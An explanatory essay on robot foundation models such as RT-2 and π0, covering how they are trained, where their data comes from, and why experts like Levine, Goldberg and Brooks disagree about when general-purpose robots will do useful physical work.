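# When Robot Foundation Models Will Do Economically Useful Physical Work, and Why It Is Hard to Predict

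## What robot foundation models are and what is being predicted

A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on recordings of many tasks, and often of many robots, as a common starting point for controlling any of them. The idea follows large language models, where one network trained on a huge amount of text took over jobs that used to need separate programs. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the current boom to July 2023, when Google announced a robot model called RT-2. Since then, large companies and start-ups in the United States and China have invested heavily in general-purpose robots. Some roboticists expect these robots to do paid physical work at scale in a few years, while others expect it to take well over a decade. They disagree partly about the technology and partly because they apply the word "useful"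 to very different jobs.

### Programmed motions and learned ones

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered machine that senses itself or its surroundings and acts physically on the world. Many robots use no AI, such as the surgical arms that a surgeon steers remotely. An ordinary factory arm needs little, because the assembly line delivers each part to the same place and the arm repeats the same weld along a path an engineer programmed.

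This works as long as the world matches the program. *π0* (2024), the start-up Physical Intelligence's announcement of its first model, gives an example of where it stops working. A robot can sometimes fold a T-shirt lying flat on a table by repeating a fixed set of motions, but it can't fold a heap of tangled laundry that way, because cloth crumples in too many ways for any one set of motions to fit.

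A robot that learns uses a network, rather than a stored path, to turn the latest camera images and an instruction into its next movement. It runs the network repeatedly as it works, so if a sleeve lands in the wrong place while the robot is folding a shirt, the new images change its next movements. Nobody can tell in advance from a program how the robot will behave, so engineers have to run it many times to find out how reliable it is.

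### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the models behind the boom are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction in words and output motor commands. RT-2 already worked this way. In one example, Google's software sent the model a picture from the robot's camera and a prompt asking how the robot should move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The model returned a short string of numbers representing a position, an angle and an opening width for the gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the process repeated. One task could take dozens of these cycles. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, said in an interview quoted by Lee that the robot recordings contained nothing about Taylor Swift, so the model must have connected her name to her face using what it had learned from the internet.

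Hausman later co-founded Physical Intelligence, which built the model π0 ("pi-zero"). The paper *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the model in enough detail to trace how it turns camera images into gripper movements.

Black and colleagues built π0 from PaliGemma, an open-source vision-language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that already linked images to text. PaliGemma gave π0 a general knowledge of objects such as socks, plates and bins that no robot dataset could match. To see how much this helped, the team also built a smaller model without PaliGemma. On an easy version of a table-clearing task, scored by the share of objects placed in the right container, π0 scored 0.97 and the smaller model 0.44. But the smaller model also had only a seventh as many parameters, and the team acknowledges that it could not separate the effect of size from the effect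 of starting with PaliGemma.

π0 adds an "action expert" to PaliGemma, another 300 million parameters that deal only with the robot's joints and movements. The combined network receives two or three camera images, the instruction, and the current angle of each joint. It outputs a chunk of 50 movements, which is one second of motion at π0's top rate of 50 commands a second. Then it takes in new images and computes another chunk.

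The action expert produces these movements by a method called flow matching. The difficulty it addresses is that people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach to the left of a mug and half to the right, a network that predicts the average movement will knock the mug over. In training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk of movements *a* and some random noise *ε*, and mixes them as

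x(τ) = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). The network sees the mixture and the camera images, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise towards the movement. At work the robot starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps, x ← x + 0.1·v, where v is the network's prediction at that point. It arrives at one definite way round the mug.

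The examples come from demonstration data, which are recordings of a task together with the movements that accomplished it. π0 trained on about 10,000 hours of them (a little over one robot-year, the 8,760 hours one robot would record by running non-stop for a year), along with public datasets. The company's own recordings covered 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. To let one network control them all, Black and colleagues wrote every robot's movements as a list of 18 numbers, the most that any of the robots needs, and filled the unused places with zeros. To keep the most-recorded tasks, such as laundry, from dominating the training, they weighted each combination of task and robot by its number of samples to the power 0.43, so a combination with a hundred times more data counts only about seven times as much.

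After this broad training, the model can attempt many tasks, but mostly without much skill. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset for one task, site or robot. The simplest tasks needed about 5 hours of recordings and the hardest 100 or more. The two stages deliberately use different kinds of data. The large, rougher collection used first includes many mistakes and recoveries, but a robot trained only on it works clumsily. Fine-tuning uses polished demonstrations, which contain so few mistakes that a robot trained only on them never learns how to recover from one.

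So far, broad training mainly reduces the amount of new data needed. When Black and colleagues taught robots to put a plastic container in a microwave, π0 clearly beat older methods after one hour of demonstrations but only roughly matched them after five. These comparisons are rough, with ten trials per method, but needing less new data matters a great deal if each new customer wants a different task.

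Imitation also limits a robot to human performance at best, and the robot's errors compound, because one slip puts the arm in a position that the recordings never covered. The remedy is practice by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) had robots attempt a task repeatedly while people marked each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned to estimate from the images how many steps remained until success. The software tagged an action as positive if it brought success closer than that network had predicted, or if it was a human correction, and as negative otherwise. The team then retrained the robot's model on all the data, good and bad, with the tags attached. When the robot is put to work, its model always receives the positive tag.

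On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied clothes, this practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Physical Intelligence ran these tests itself, and each result came from a version of the model that had practised that one task. Physical Intelligence then extended the tagging idea to its general model in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The company labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, which let it train on failed attempts and video of people as well as on good demonstrations. The paper reports that the single resulting model matched the success rates of the specialised versions on laundry, coffee and boxes.

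### Where the training data come from

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons. The largest train on tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). No comparable record of robot movements existed, so companies have to make their own data, and every method of making it leaves something out.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, produces the training data that most closely matches what the robot will have to do. The journalist Joanna Stern described on Science Friday how an operator elsewhere controls a household robot with a virtual reality headset and arm controllers. A reporter for Understanding AI watched men in China teleoperate humanoid robots that opened fridges and swept up trash. Collecting data this way is slow because each hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time on a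 real robot. For RT-2, Google's workers needed 17 months and 13 robots to record 130,000 demonstrations. Some robots are also hard to control well enough to record good demonstrations, such as a pair of heavy industrial arms that Physical Intelligence mentions. The data often lacks touch as well. π0 received images and joint angles, but no measure of how hard the gripper was pressing.

Hand-held grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. For *探秘AI新势力丨机器人如何在真实世界学本领？*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Sun and Li (2026) visited a "data factory" in Shanghai. Workers there tidy objects and arrange plates while wearing headsets and wrist cameras, or holding the kind of gripper that a robot would use. Collecting data this way is cheaper than using a robot and can be done anywhere a person can go. But because a person's arm did the reaching, the recording does not show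 whether a given robot's arm could follow the same path, or how much effort that would take.

Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data. Shao (2026) reports in Fortune, in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, that start-ups now pay gig workers to film themselves doing physical work. In November 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of first-person recordings with head and hand positions tracked throughout, which helps because software can translate a hand's path into a gripper's path. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that ordinary video of hands lacks joint forces, touch, and information about the limits of a particular robot's motors. In his interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says that a video also contains far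 more detail than any task requires, so a network that merely predicts video may use its capacity on irrelevant details such as clouds. He compares this to watching a year of sport before finding out that you will have to play tennis. He expects models that already control robots to get more out of video, because their purpose determines which details matter.

Simulation is cheap and safe, and it can run as fast as the computers allow. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review questions whether it can replace real-world data, because simulators often fail to reproduce the messiness of physical environments and favour situations their designers prepared for. Simulators also need to be calibrated against real-world data, so they reduce the need for it but don't eliminate it.

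Robots at work record the conditions that customers care about, including failures. But someone must first have a robot good enough to put to work. The recordings also cover only the work the robots do. A fleet that packs parcels all day collects a lot of data, but none of it shows how to handle dishes.

This last source is the basis of the data flywheel, a loop in which robots doing useful work collect data that improves them, which wins them more work and so more data. Levine told Patel that he thinks about timelines in terms of when this loop starts, and that he does not expect the technology to be finished on a particular date. He also described a trade-off between how broad a robot's first job is and how soon it can be deployed. For the loop to work, customers must find the early robots worth having, the recordings must show what went wrong and what would have been better, and improvement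 at one job must carry over to others, or each new job will need its own flywheel. Companies already feed corrections from working robots back into training, which completes a first pass through the loop but does not yet prove that it can sustain itself.

### Four milestones

"When will robots be useful?" has no single answer, because it runs together at least four events that could lie decades apart.

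1. First paid task: a robot does one job at one site, with little human help, for a customer who pays because the work is useful. An example is packing online orders at a warehouse bench.
2. Quick transfer: engineers set up the same model for a new task or site within days and with little new data. The model that packs orders on Monday is smoothing metal parts in a workshop by Friday.
3. Unaided household: a robot runs an ordinary home for months without human help. It cooks dinner for six o'clock, does the laundry on Saturdays and copes when somebody rearranges the fridge.
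4. Most manual work: robots can do most physical jobs at or below the cost of human labour. A building firm could hire robots for the roofing, the plumbing and the clearing-up, and would save money by it.

The first paid task has arguably happened. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, a company that earns revenue from robots packing real orders in American warehouses. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, remote staff helped for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and whether that counts as "little" help is a matter of judgment. The figure also covers only one shift, which the companies chose to show. Revenue for the firm that deploys a robot need not mean revenue for the firm that makes the model. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no revenue in October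 2026, when it was negotiating a valuation of about $20 billion. The research group Epoch AI notes that the robot tasks now in commercial use are mostly simple ones, which purpose-built systems already do well.

The evidence for quick transfer is promising but anecdotal. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) introduced a service that lets customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model and run it on their robots. After four days of repeated training and testing with the service, a firm called Almond had a robot removing rough edges from spacers, small parts that go into the robot itself. The announcement doesn't give the success rate for that job or the hours of data used, and both would matter in deciding whether the milestone has been reached.

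Running a household unaided is a much more demanding milestone. In the version Levine described to Patel, the owner explains the household's routine once and the robot follows it for six months or a year. A warehouse robot that calls for help once a shift may well be worth its cost, but a household robot that needed help that often would fail this test. Patel suggested that a robot able to run a house could also do most blue-collar work. Levine declined to say what share of physical labour that would be, and his caution seems right, because housework doesn't include jobs like putting up scaffolding or working on a slaughter line. The fourth milestone also adds a condition on price, and a robot that keeps house well could still cost more than a housekeeper.

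So one person can consistently believe that useful robots are already here, five years off and thirty years off, if "useful" means something different in each case. Two people who give the same year may also be predicting different things.

### How to read a forecast

The dates of future milestones are uncertain, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have been reached. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster puts that chance at 10% and 90%, so there is an 80% chance, in the forecaster's view, that the milestone will be reached between them.

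A hypothetical forecast for the unaided household might have a 10th percentile of 2029, a median of 2036 and a 90th percentile of 2060. This means a 10% chance that such a robot arrives by 2029 and a 10% chance that there is still none at the end of 2060. The range extends 7 years before the median and 24 years after it. Forecasts of new technology tend to be skewed this way because an invention cannot arrive before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely. The skew also usually makes the median later than the single most likely year.

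The range can matter more than the median. Someone deciding whether to train as a warehouse packer has reason to look at the early end, and an investor who must be repaid by 2035 has reason to look at the late end. The range also determines what would count against the forecast. If no such robot existed in 2045, that would count against a forecaster who had given the same median with a 90th percentile of 2040, but not against the invented forecaster.

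Surveys use another kind of median. When a hundred experts each name a year, the median is the year that splits their answers in half. The spread of the answers shows how much the experts disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. All hundred could name 2035 even if each considered it little better than a guess.

Many public predictions about robots come without a range. In 2025, Patel asked Levine for his 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the household robot. Levine talked about the flywheel instead, and settled on a median of five years only after more pressing. The same median could come from a forecaster who is nearly certain of 2030 or from one who would not be surprised to wait until 2050.

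## The case that useful general-purpose robots are a few years away

Levine, who teaches at Berkeley and has worked on robots since 2014, argued in detail for an early date in his September 2025 interview with Patel. He has a stake in the answer because his company, Physical Intelligence, raises money on the prospect that general-purpose robots will work. He hoped a robot would be doing something useful for real people within one or two years, and he gave five years as his median for a robot that runs a household. The evidence for these two forecasts differs.

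### Where the five-year figure came from

When Patel first asked for a year, Levine said the start of the flywheel "could be very soon". He called single-digit years "very realistic" for something people would actually care about, and hoped for one or two. His standard for this was modest. The robot would have to do something somebody wants done, competently enough for real use.

Patel then asked about a robot that could keep house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine thought this would probably take less than ten years, provided that researchers worked on it, they had a bit of luck, and things went roughly to plan. When Patel asked whether his median was more than five years, Levine answered, "I think five is a good median."

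Levine's median is therefore less firm than it looks. "Under ten years if we're lucky" describes a good outcome, but a median also has to allow for bad luck. Levine may have adjusted for that, but he didn't explain how he got from that remark to his median, and he chose the bottom of the range that Patel had offered him. The summary published with the episode gives his median simply as "2030".

Patel also tried to extend the forecast to most blue-collar work. Levine replied that coding assistants had made programmers more productive without replacing them, and that he expected something similar from robots. Patel then estimated that language models earned $20–30 billion a year, about a thousandth of the $30–40 trillion for all knowledge work, and asked whether robots would do that share of physical work in five years. Levine wouldn't commit to that either. His median is for a robot that can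 run a household unaided, and he gave no date for most manual work.

### The five premises

Robots can now build on the knowledge in language and vision models, and Levine considers this recent AI's main contribution to robotics. His example is a sign warning of a slippery floor. A vision-language model can infer that someone who walks there might fall, so a robot built on one doesn't have to fall to learn this.

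The difficulty is getting the robot to use that knowledge at the right moment. In a May 2026 interview with Heater, *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, Levine described a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away. Most chatbots, if asked, would recommend washing it again. In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine* (2026), he described a robot that put the utensils in the oven when it couldn't open the cutlery drawer. Levine sees such failures as progress, because two years earlier the company was struggling with basic motor skills, and errors of judgement are closer to problems that language-model researchers already have tools for. But he also told Heater that common sense remains especially hard.

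Levine's next premise is that a robot with enough varied skills will combine them in new ways, as language models do. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet that dictionaries use for pronunciation, though it has presumably never seen a recipe written that way. Levine told Patel about a laundry robot that picked up two T-shirts by mistake and threw the extra one back in the bin, which nobody had expected.

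Patel was not sure that the comparison holds. Internet text contains countless things that nobody collected on purpose, while a robot company has to record its data deliberately. A barista also restocks shelves, fixes the machine and walks to the till, and if every such subtask takes thousands of recordings, the list of things to record may never end. The T-shirt example doesn't resolve this doubt, because Levine acknowledged to The Peterman Post that some "detective work" could trace the behaviour to a piece of training data. The π0.7 model is better evidence. Ai and colleagues report "the first signs of compositional generalization", including a robot that folded laundry although nobody had recorded laundry folding on that type of robot. That result came seven months after the interview and supports Levine's view, but it is still far from showing that a robot can improvise through a working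 day.

Levine argues that robots will progress from narrow tasks to broad ones, as coding assistants did. Early assistants tried to complete a function and got perhaps half of it right. By September 2025 the best could draft most of a routine change to a program, and programmers had handed over more work as the tools improved. Levine expects customers to trust a robot first with making coffee and eventually with running a coffee shop.

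However, half-right code was useful from the start because a programmer could fix it. Levine told The Peterman Post that users of early chatbots could likewise keep rewording a request until they got what they wanted, but a robot delivers its full value only when it works alone, and constant correction is "almost antithetical" to that. If a robot folds half the laundry badly, its owner may save no time. Robots therefore have to be more reliable than early coding assistants were before their scope can begin to widen, and Levine named this as the main risk to his single-digit forecast.

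A company also has to pay to build every robot, while it can copy software almost for free, but falling hardware prices support Levine's case. The research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, the arms he later bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000, and Physical Intelligence was paying about $3,000 per arm in 2025. These prices aren't directly comparable. Levine expects prices to fall much further, partly because a robot that uses vision to correct its movements doesn't need such precise machinery.

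Levine would deal with imperfect reliability by having people and robots work together. He expects the pair to do better than either alone, and the person's help also provides training data. People can help without controlling the robot remotely. Once the company's models were good enough, staff could improve them just by standing nearby and telling the robot which dish to pick up next. Patel objected that companies had already deployed language models very widely without any obvious cycle in which use produces data that improves the models. Levine thought such a cycle was close to working for language models too, with people involved. He also saw an advantage in physical work, because anyone can see that a shirt is badly folded, while a user may never discover that a chatbot's answer was wrong.

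A few dozen human corrections can be enough to fix a robot's mistake. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview published in January 2026 by Sequoia Capital, the Physical Intelligence researcher Tobi Springenberg described a robot that pressed coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table. After people had corrected 30 to 50 attempts, it pressed gently. Sequoia is an investor in Physical Intelligence. When the interviewer asked whether learning to press coffee made the robot any better at folding boxes, Springenberg said it did not. The same method works for both jobs, but for now people have to supply corrections for each.

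Levine is also assuming that the amount of help will fall far enough for the robot to cover its costs. That can be hard to judge from a demonstration. He told The Peterman Post that during the company's 13-hour espresso run, a person updated the robot's instructions about every five minutes, which comes to roughly 150 times. Some were drink orders, which any café has to take. Others told the robot to clean the machine, which a barista would do without being told. The company is trying to automate these higher-level commands.

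The last premise is that researchers already have most of the pieces. Levine told Patel that the remaining work is to combine known methods in the right way, without profoundly different ideas, but that this can be just as difficult. He compared the work to the Apollo programme. Patel pointed out that a household robot has to react fast, remember what happened hours ago and run a large model, all with the same limited computing power. By his estimate, the company's model took a tenth of a second to respond, had a couple of billion parameters and remembered only the last second. Levine suggested using more compact forms of memory and moving some of the computation off the robot, but said he hadn't yet got to the systems problem.

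Part of that gap has since closed. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. Ten minutes is still far short of the six months Levine wants a household robot to work for, but the improvement was quick and fits his view that good engineering will solve many of the remaining problems. He now seems to expect reliability to require more invention. He told The Peterman Post that the existing pieces are very good, but that the last few percentage points require "new innovations in technology".

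These premises make a stronger case for an early start than for a housekeeper in five years. Companies can start early with structured jobs, but Levine acknowledged to The Peterman Post that each piece of data from those jobs adds less than one from a home. The first useful robots could therefore arrive on time without bringing the household robot much closer. The difference between 2030 and 2045 depends on how fast robots improve once the flywheel is turning, which Levine didn't estimate. He did estimate that the company's data collection was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text. When Patel asked whether robots would need 100 or 1,000 times more data, Levine said that nobody knew.

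### What the founders have said since

Hausman, who runs Physical Intelligence, sounded surprised by the pace when he spoke to Sequoia Capital in late 2025. The company had expected to take about five years to get a robot doing something valuable in a commercial setting, and he said it had done so about two months earlier. But he thought homes were perhaps not the best place to start, because they demand a great deal of generalization and raise privacy and safety concerns. When an interviewer brought up the long history of self-driving cars and asked how long generalization and performance would take, Hausman explained why robots might be easier in some ways and harder in others, but did not give a year.

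In March 2026, Hausman discussed with The Generalist the risk of commercializing too early and the need for robots to be far more reliable than language models. The worry about commercializing comes from the field's history. Hausman had earlier told Sequoia Capital that robotics start-ups tend to begin with a grand vision, choose one application, cut corners to make it work and end up as, say, warehouse-picking companies.

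The founders also place their technology early in its development. According to the description of Y Combinator's *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026), the Physical Intelligence team calls the current stage the "GPT-1 moment". OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, more than four years before the public took up ChatGPT. Levine told The Peterman Post that language-model developers can add data and computation and expect a better model, while roboticists are still working out what to scale. He said this is why the timing is so hard to predict.

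He did give The Peterman Post some dates. Deployments in structured settings might take off "now or next year", and those in less structured settings, such as homes, might take a few more years but probably not a decade. These dates were for when robots would start to collect data that improves them, while his forecast to Patel was for a robot that runs a household unaided by 2030. If data collection in homes begins in 2029, for example, that would leave about a year to develop such a robot. Both forecasts could then come true only if progress after that start is very fast, or if data from other settings has already produced most of the needed improvement.

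Heater complained to Levine that everything in robotics is perpetually five to ten years away. "Because that's about as far as we can reasonably see things," Levine replied, partly joking. If he is right, a five-year forecast may reflect how far ahead anyone can see as much as the state of the technology.

### Whether the "one or two years" hope came true

By the standard Levine gave Patel, it did so early. If Hausman remembers correctly, the company's first commercially useful deployment came around the time of the interview. By February 2026, two of Physical Intelligence's partners had paying customers. Ultra's robots pack goods in warehouses, and Weave's fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Remote staff step in when the robots get stuck, but Levine's standard was only that robots competently do work that real people want done, and he had always expected people to help.

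He had said the date he cared about was when the flywheel would start, and it is unclear whether it has. In May 2026 he told Heater that the company's own deployments, which folded boxes for a chocolate maker across the street and made coffee in the office, were "really experiments". When The Peterman Post asked him for a roadmap, he said one of the major steps still ahead was a robot that could enter a setting it wasn't trained for and keep improving from its own experience until it was reliable enough for practical use. If "one or two years" referred to that step, it could still happen in time, since the two years end in September 2027.

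Physical Intelligence warned that real-world applications "are not easy" when it opened its models to outside developers in October 2026. According to Dina, it added that construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each take an entire company. Turning a good general model into a product may therefore take years of work. But Skild AI, a rival that also builds general software for robots, said in September that its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year.

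Others in the industry go much further than Levine. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the "ChatGPT moment for robotics" had arrived. In Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, the head of the humanoid maker Neura Robotics predicts that robots will take over every physical task within two to five years. Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had begun early production on a line designed for a million humanoids a year. A factory's capacity doesn't show that there is work for its robots, and Palihapitiya also cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that robots are currently cheaper than people for only 0.3% of American working time.

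## The cases for a longer wait

Ken Goldberg and Rodney Brooks have both founded companies whose robots work for paying customers, and both expect general-purpose robots to take much longer than Levine does. Goldberg teaches at Berkeley, as Levine does, and co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. Brooks began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Both accept that a robot can do a narrow job profitably. Goldberg expects a long wait because companies have far too little data to train a robot to do many jobs. Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. If he is right, spending more on the same kind of data would not help much.

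### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an August 2025 editorial in Science Robotics, Goldberg accepts that networks trained on enough data will eventually beat hand-built methods and produce general-purpose robots, but he has doubts about when. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model, a figure he credits to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

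The 100,000-year figure is easy to check roughly for text. Someone who read five tokens a second without stopping would read about 160 million a year, or 16 trillion in 100,000 years. That is close to the tens of trillions that the largest language models train on.

Robots have no such ready-made record to learn from. The largest dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of robot experience, which many people and robots recorded together in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would be 100,000 years away.

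Goldberg can't have meant this as a forecast, since he also hopes to live to see such robots. To turn the gap into a waiting time, he has to assume that companies keep collecting data at the same rate and that robots need as much data as language models did. But companies are adding operators and robots, and if the amount they record doubled every year, they would close the gap in about 17 years.

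Robots could need more or less data than Goldberg assumes. In an interview republished as The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says they will probably need much more than language models, because physical work is more complex. But a VLA starts from a network that has already learned from the internet what a plate is, so it only needs robot data to learn how to handle one.

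Time is also a poor unit for comparing the two. A person reads a few tokens a second, while a VLA turns each camera image into hundreds. Measured in tokens, a year of robot recordings is therefore far bigger than a year of reading, although successive images mostly repeat each other. This may partly explain why Levine's estimate of the gap is at least a thousand times smaller than Goldberg's. Levine told Patel that his company's data fell short by a factor of 10 to 100.

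Goldberg's forecast is much milder than his headline. The interviewer asked about claims that humanoids would soon outdo human surgeons, and he replied that this would not happen in two years, five years "or even 10 years". He gave no later date. Someone who accepted the whole editorial could still expect a household robot in the late 2030s.

### Why Goldberg would start with engineering

Simulation has not filled the gap because it has worked badly for handling objects, although Goldberg says it works well for drones, walking robots and even backflips. When a gripper closes on a glass, small patches of the two surfaces touch, the materials deform slightly, and the friction depends on roughness too fine to see. Engineers can't measure these things well enough to model them. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass, so a grip that always holds in simulation may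 slip in a real kitchen.

Internet video shows real physics but records too little of it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video by Goldberg's count, much of it showing people cooking or folding things. To learn from it, a robot needs the path of each finger in three dimensions, which software can only roughly recover from a flat picture. Goldberg does not expect researchers to solve this in the foreseeable future. Factory robots could supply exact records of their own movements, but their owners save little of the data, and a million repetitions of the same weld would teach a general-purpose robot almost nothing.

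Goldberg would therefore begin with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". A parcel-sorting robot might use a trained network to choose where to grip, ordinary geometry to calculate the joint angles that put the gripper there, and a planning program to find a path that doesn't hit the side of the bin. Because these modules are separate, engineers can test each one, identify which one failed, and replace it when a better one is available. That makes it easier to reach the reliability a warehouse will pay for. Once deployed, the robot records data while it works, and its makers use the data to move into a related task, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them.

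Goldberg profits if customers agree with him, and Levine profits if they prefer general models. But they disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since both think that working robots will have to supply most of the data. Levine hopes that a general model will soon be good enough to put robots to work in many places, while Goldberg expects companies to engineer robots for one narrow job after another. Goldberg's approach has its own weakness, because the jobs that are easiest to engineer for are also the most repetitive. Ambi had collected 22 robot-years of data by 2025, far more than the largest dataset in his comparison, but that data came from handling parcels.

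### How well the data gap has held up

Recording data has become much cheaper. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a blog post by a robotics researcher who used to favour planned, modular methods, credits ALOHA, a set of low-cost arms that a person steers by hand, and UMI, a hand-held gripper. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm cost when the author was a student. The post concludes that data will solve robotics "eventually", but its author expects recordings by people to run out, after which robots would have to improve by practising on their own. This view is closer to Goldberg's than the title implies.

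Newer video also avoids part of the problem Goldberg described, because recordings like NVIDIA's already include hand tracking. But NVIDIA's 100,000 hours are only about 11 years of video, which is much more than Goldberg's one year but still far short of 100,000 years.

The most direct challenge concerns simulation. Pulkit Agrawal, a roboticist at MIT, told NPR in March 2025 that robot models would not work "just the way they are being trained today" (Michigan Public, 2025). He agreed with Goldberg on this but favoured simulation, where a robot can repeat a task many times at little cost. He has since co-founded a start-up, Eka, whose arm can pick up keys and sort chicken nuggets, according to BGR's *This New Robot Could Be The Next Step In Replacing Humans*. The WIRED article *When Robots Have Their ChatGPT Moment, Remember These Pincers* praises the arm but notes that some experts expect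 better results from simulation mixed with human demonstrations. Success at two or three well-chosen tasks doesn't show that the arm can reliably handle many kinds of object. If it can, Goldberg will have been too pessimistic about simulated contact, and robots could gain years of practice in simulation at little cost.

### The debate in Atlanta

Three months before the editorial appeared, Goldberg had moderated a debate at ICRA, the largest robotics research conference, on the motion "Data will solve robotics and automation: true or false?" Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) summarised the debate in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, published in the same issue of Science Robotics as the editorial. According to Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, each of the six speakers had three minutes to defend an assigned side in its most extreme form, and then moved towards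 a personal view during the questions.

Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for the motion. Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said equations from physics work in controlled settings but break down outside them. Tedrake, also at MIT, showed a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples of varying size and firmness. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, he said that as his team added data from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways programmers once had to write by hand. Garg, of Georgia Tech, thought data could give a fragmented field a common foundation. He expected researchers to do a great deal of trial and error before finding the elegant theory. Engineers similarly got steam-age machines and early aircraft to work before anybody fully understood why they did.

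Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued against relying on more data. Billard, of the Swiss university EPFL, compared a robot to a student, who needs good examples more than additional ones. She considered scaling up wasteful because a new recording helps only if it contains something the earlier ones lacked. Kaelbling, of MIT, said that intelligence always combines built-in knowledge with data, and that the question is how much of each to use. She warned that systems without explicit models may work "until they suddenly don't". Park, of Seoul National University, objected to the cost of the computing and the tedious recording. He pointed out that a robot that handles more than 99% of situations can still do terrible harm in the rest.

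The speakers' own views don't divide neatly between these teams. Rus's laboratory puts sensors on volunteers as they chop vegetables, and records their fingertip pressure and gaze along with their movements. She also thinks that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, suit robots badly. Tedrake said that robots need to sense force and touch. The defenders of data were therefore asking for data that most robot companies don't collect. Synthetic data, which an audience member asked about, complicates the motion further, because the simulator that produces it is itself a model that people built from physics.

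Wang, who attended, reports that most of the audience leaned towards "false". We can't infer much from this about when robots will become useful, because the motion had no date. Even Tedrake, who argued on the side of data, said that solving robotics "may take decades". He can believe in the method and still expect results to take a long time.

### Brooks on touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks considered humanoids that could step into any manual job without changes to the workplace. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect them any time within decades. Investors were more optimistic, and valued the humanoid maker Figure at $39 billion that same month (Fortune, 2026).

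Brooks argues that speech recognition, image recognition and language models did not learn from raw data, although robot companies often cite them as proof that a large enough network can learn anything from it. Speech software first cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies, using techniques that telephone engineers developed while working out what a listener needs to hear. Image networks look for the same pattern in every part of a picture, a design based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models split text into tokens and give each one a position in a space with thousands of dimensions, where tokens used in similar ways lie close together.

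In all three cases, people already knew how to capture the signal, store it, and reproduce it for someone far away. Nobody can do this for what a fingertip feels, so the humanoid companies have no suitable touch data to feed into their networks.

To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised and she takes four times as long. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn another one the right way round, even though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings in the skin detect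 the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip.

Teleoperation loses nearly all of this. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that the operator usually feels no force at the robot's wrist, has no sense of touch through its fingers, and can do little with them except open and close them. Holson guesses that the resulting movements are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, because a robot can grip cloth in slightly the wrong place and still fold it, and a camera can show whether the grip worked. If Holson is right, this would also explain why robot companies show so much laundry, and their success with it is little evidence that their robots can do jobs such as fitting a small connector into a socket. In 2025 Tesla and Figure chose to train mainly on video of people, which contains no force data at all.

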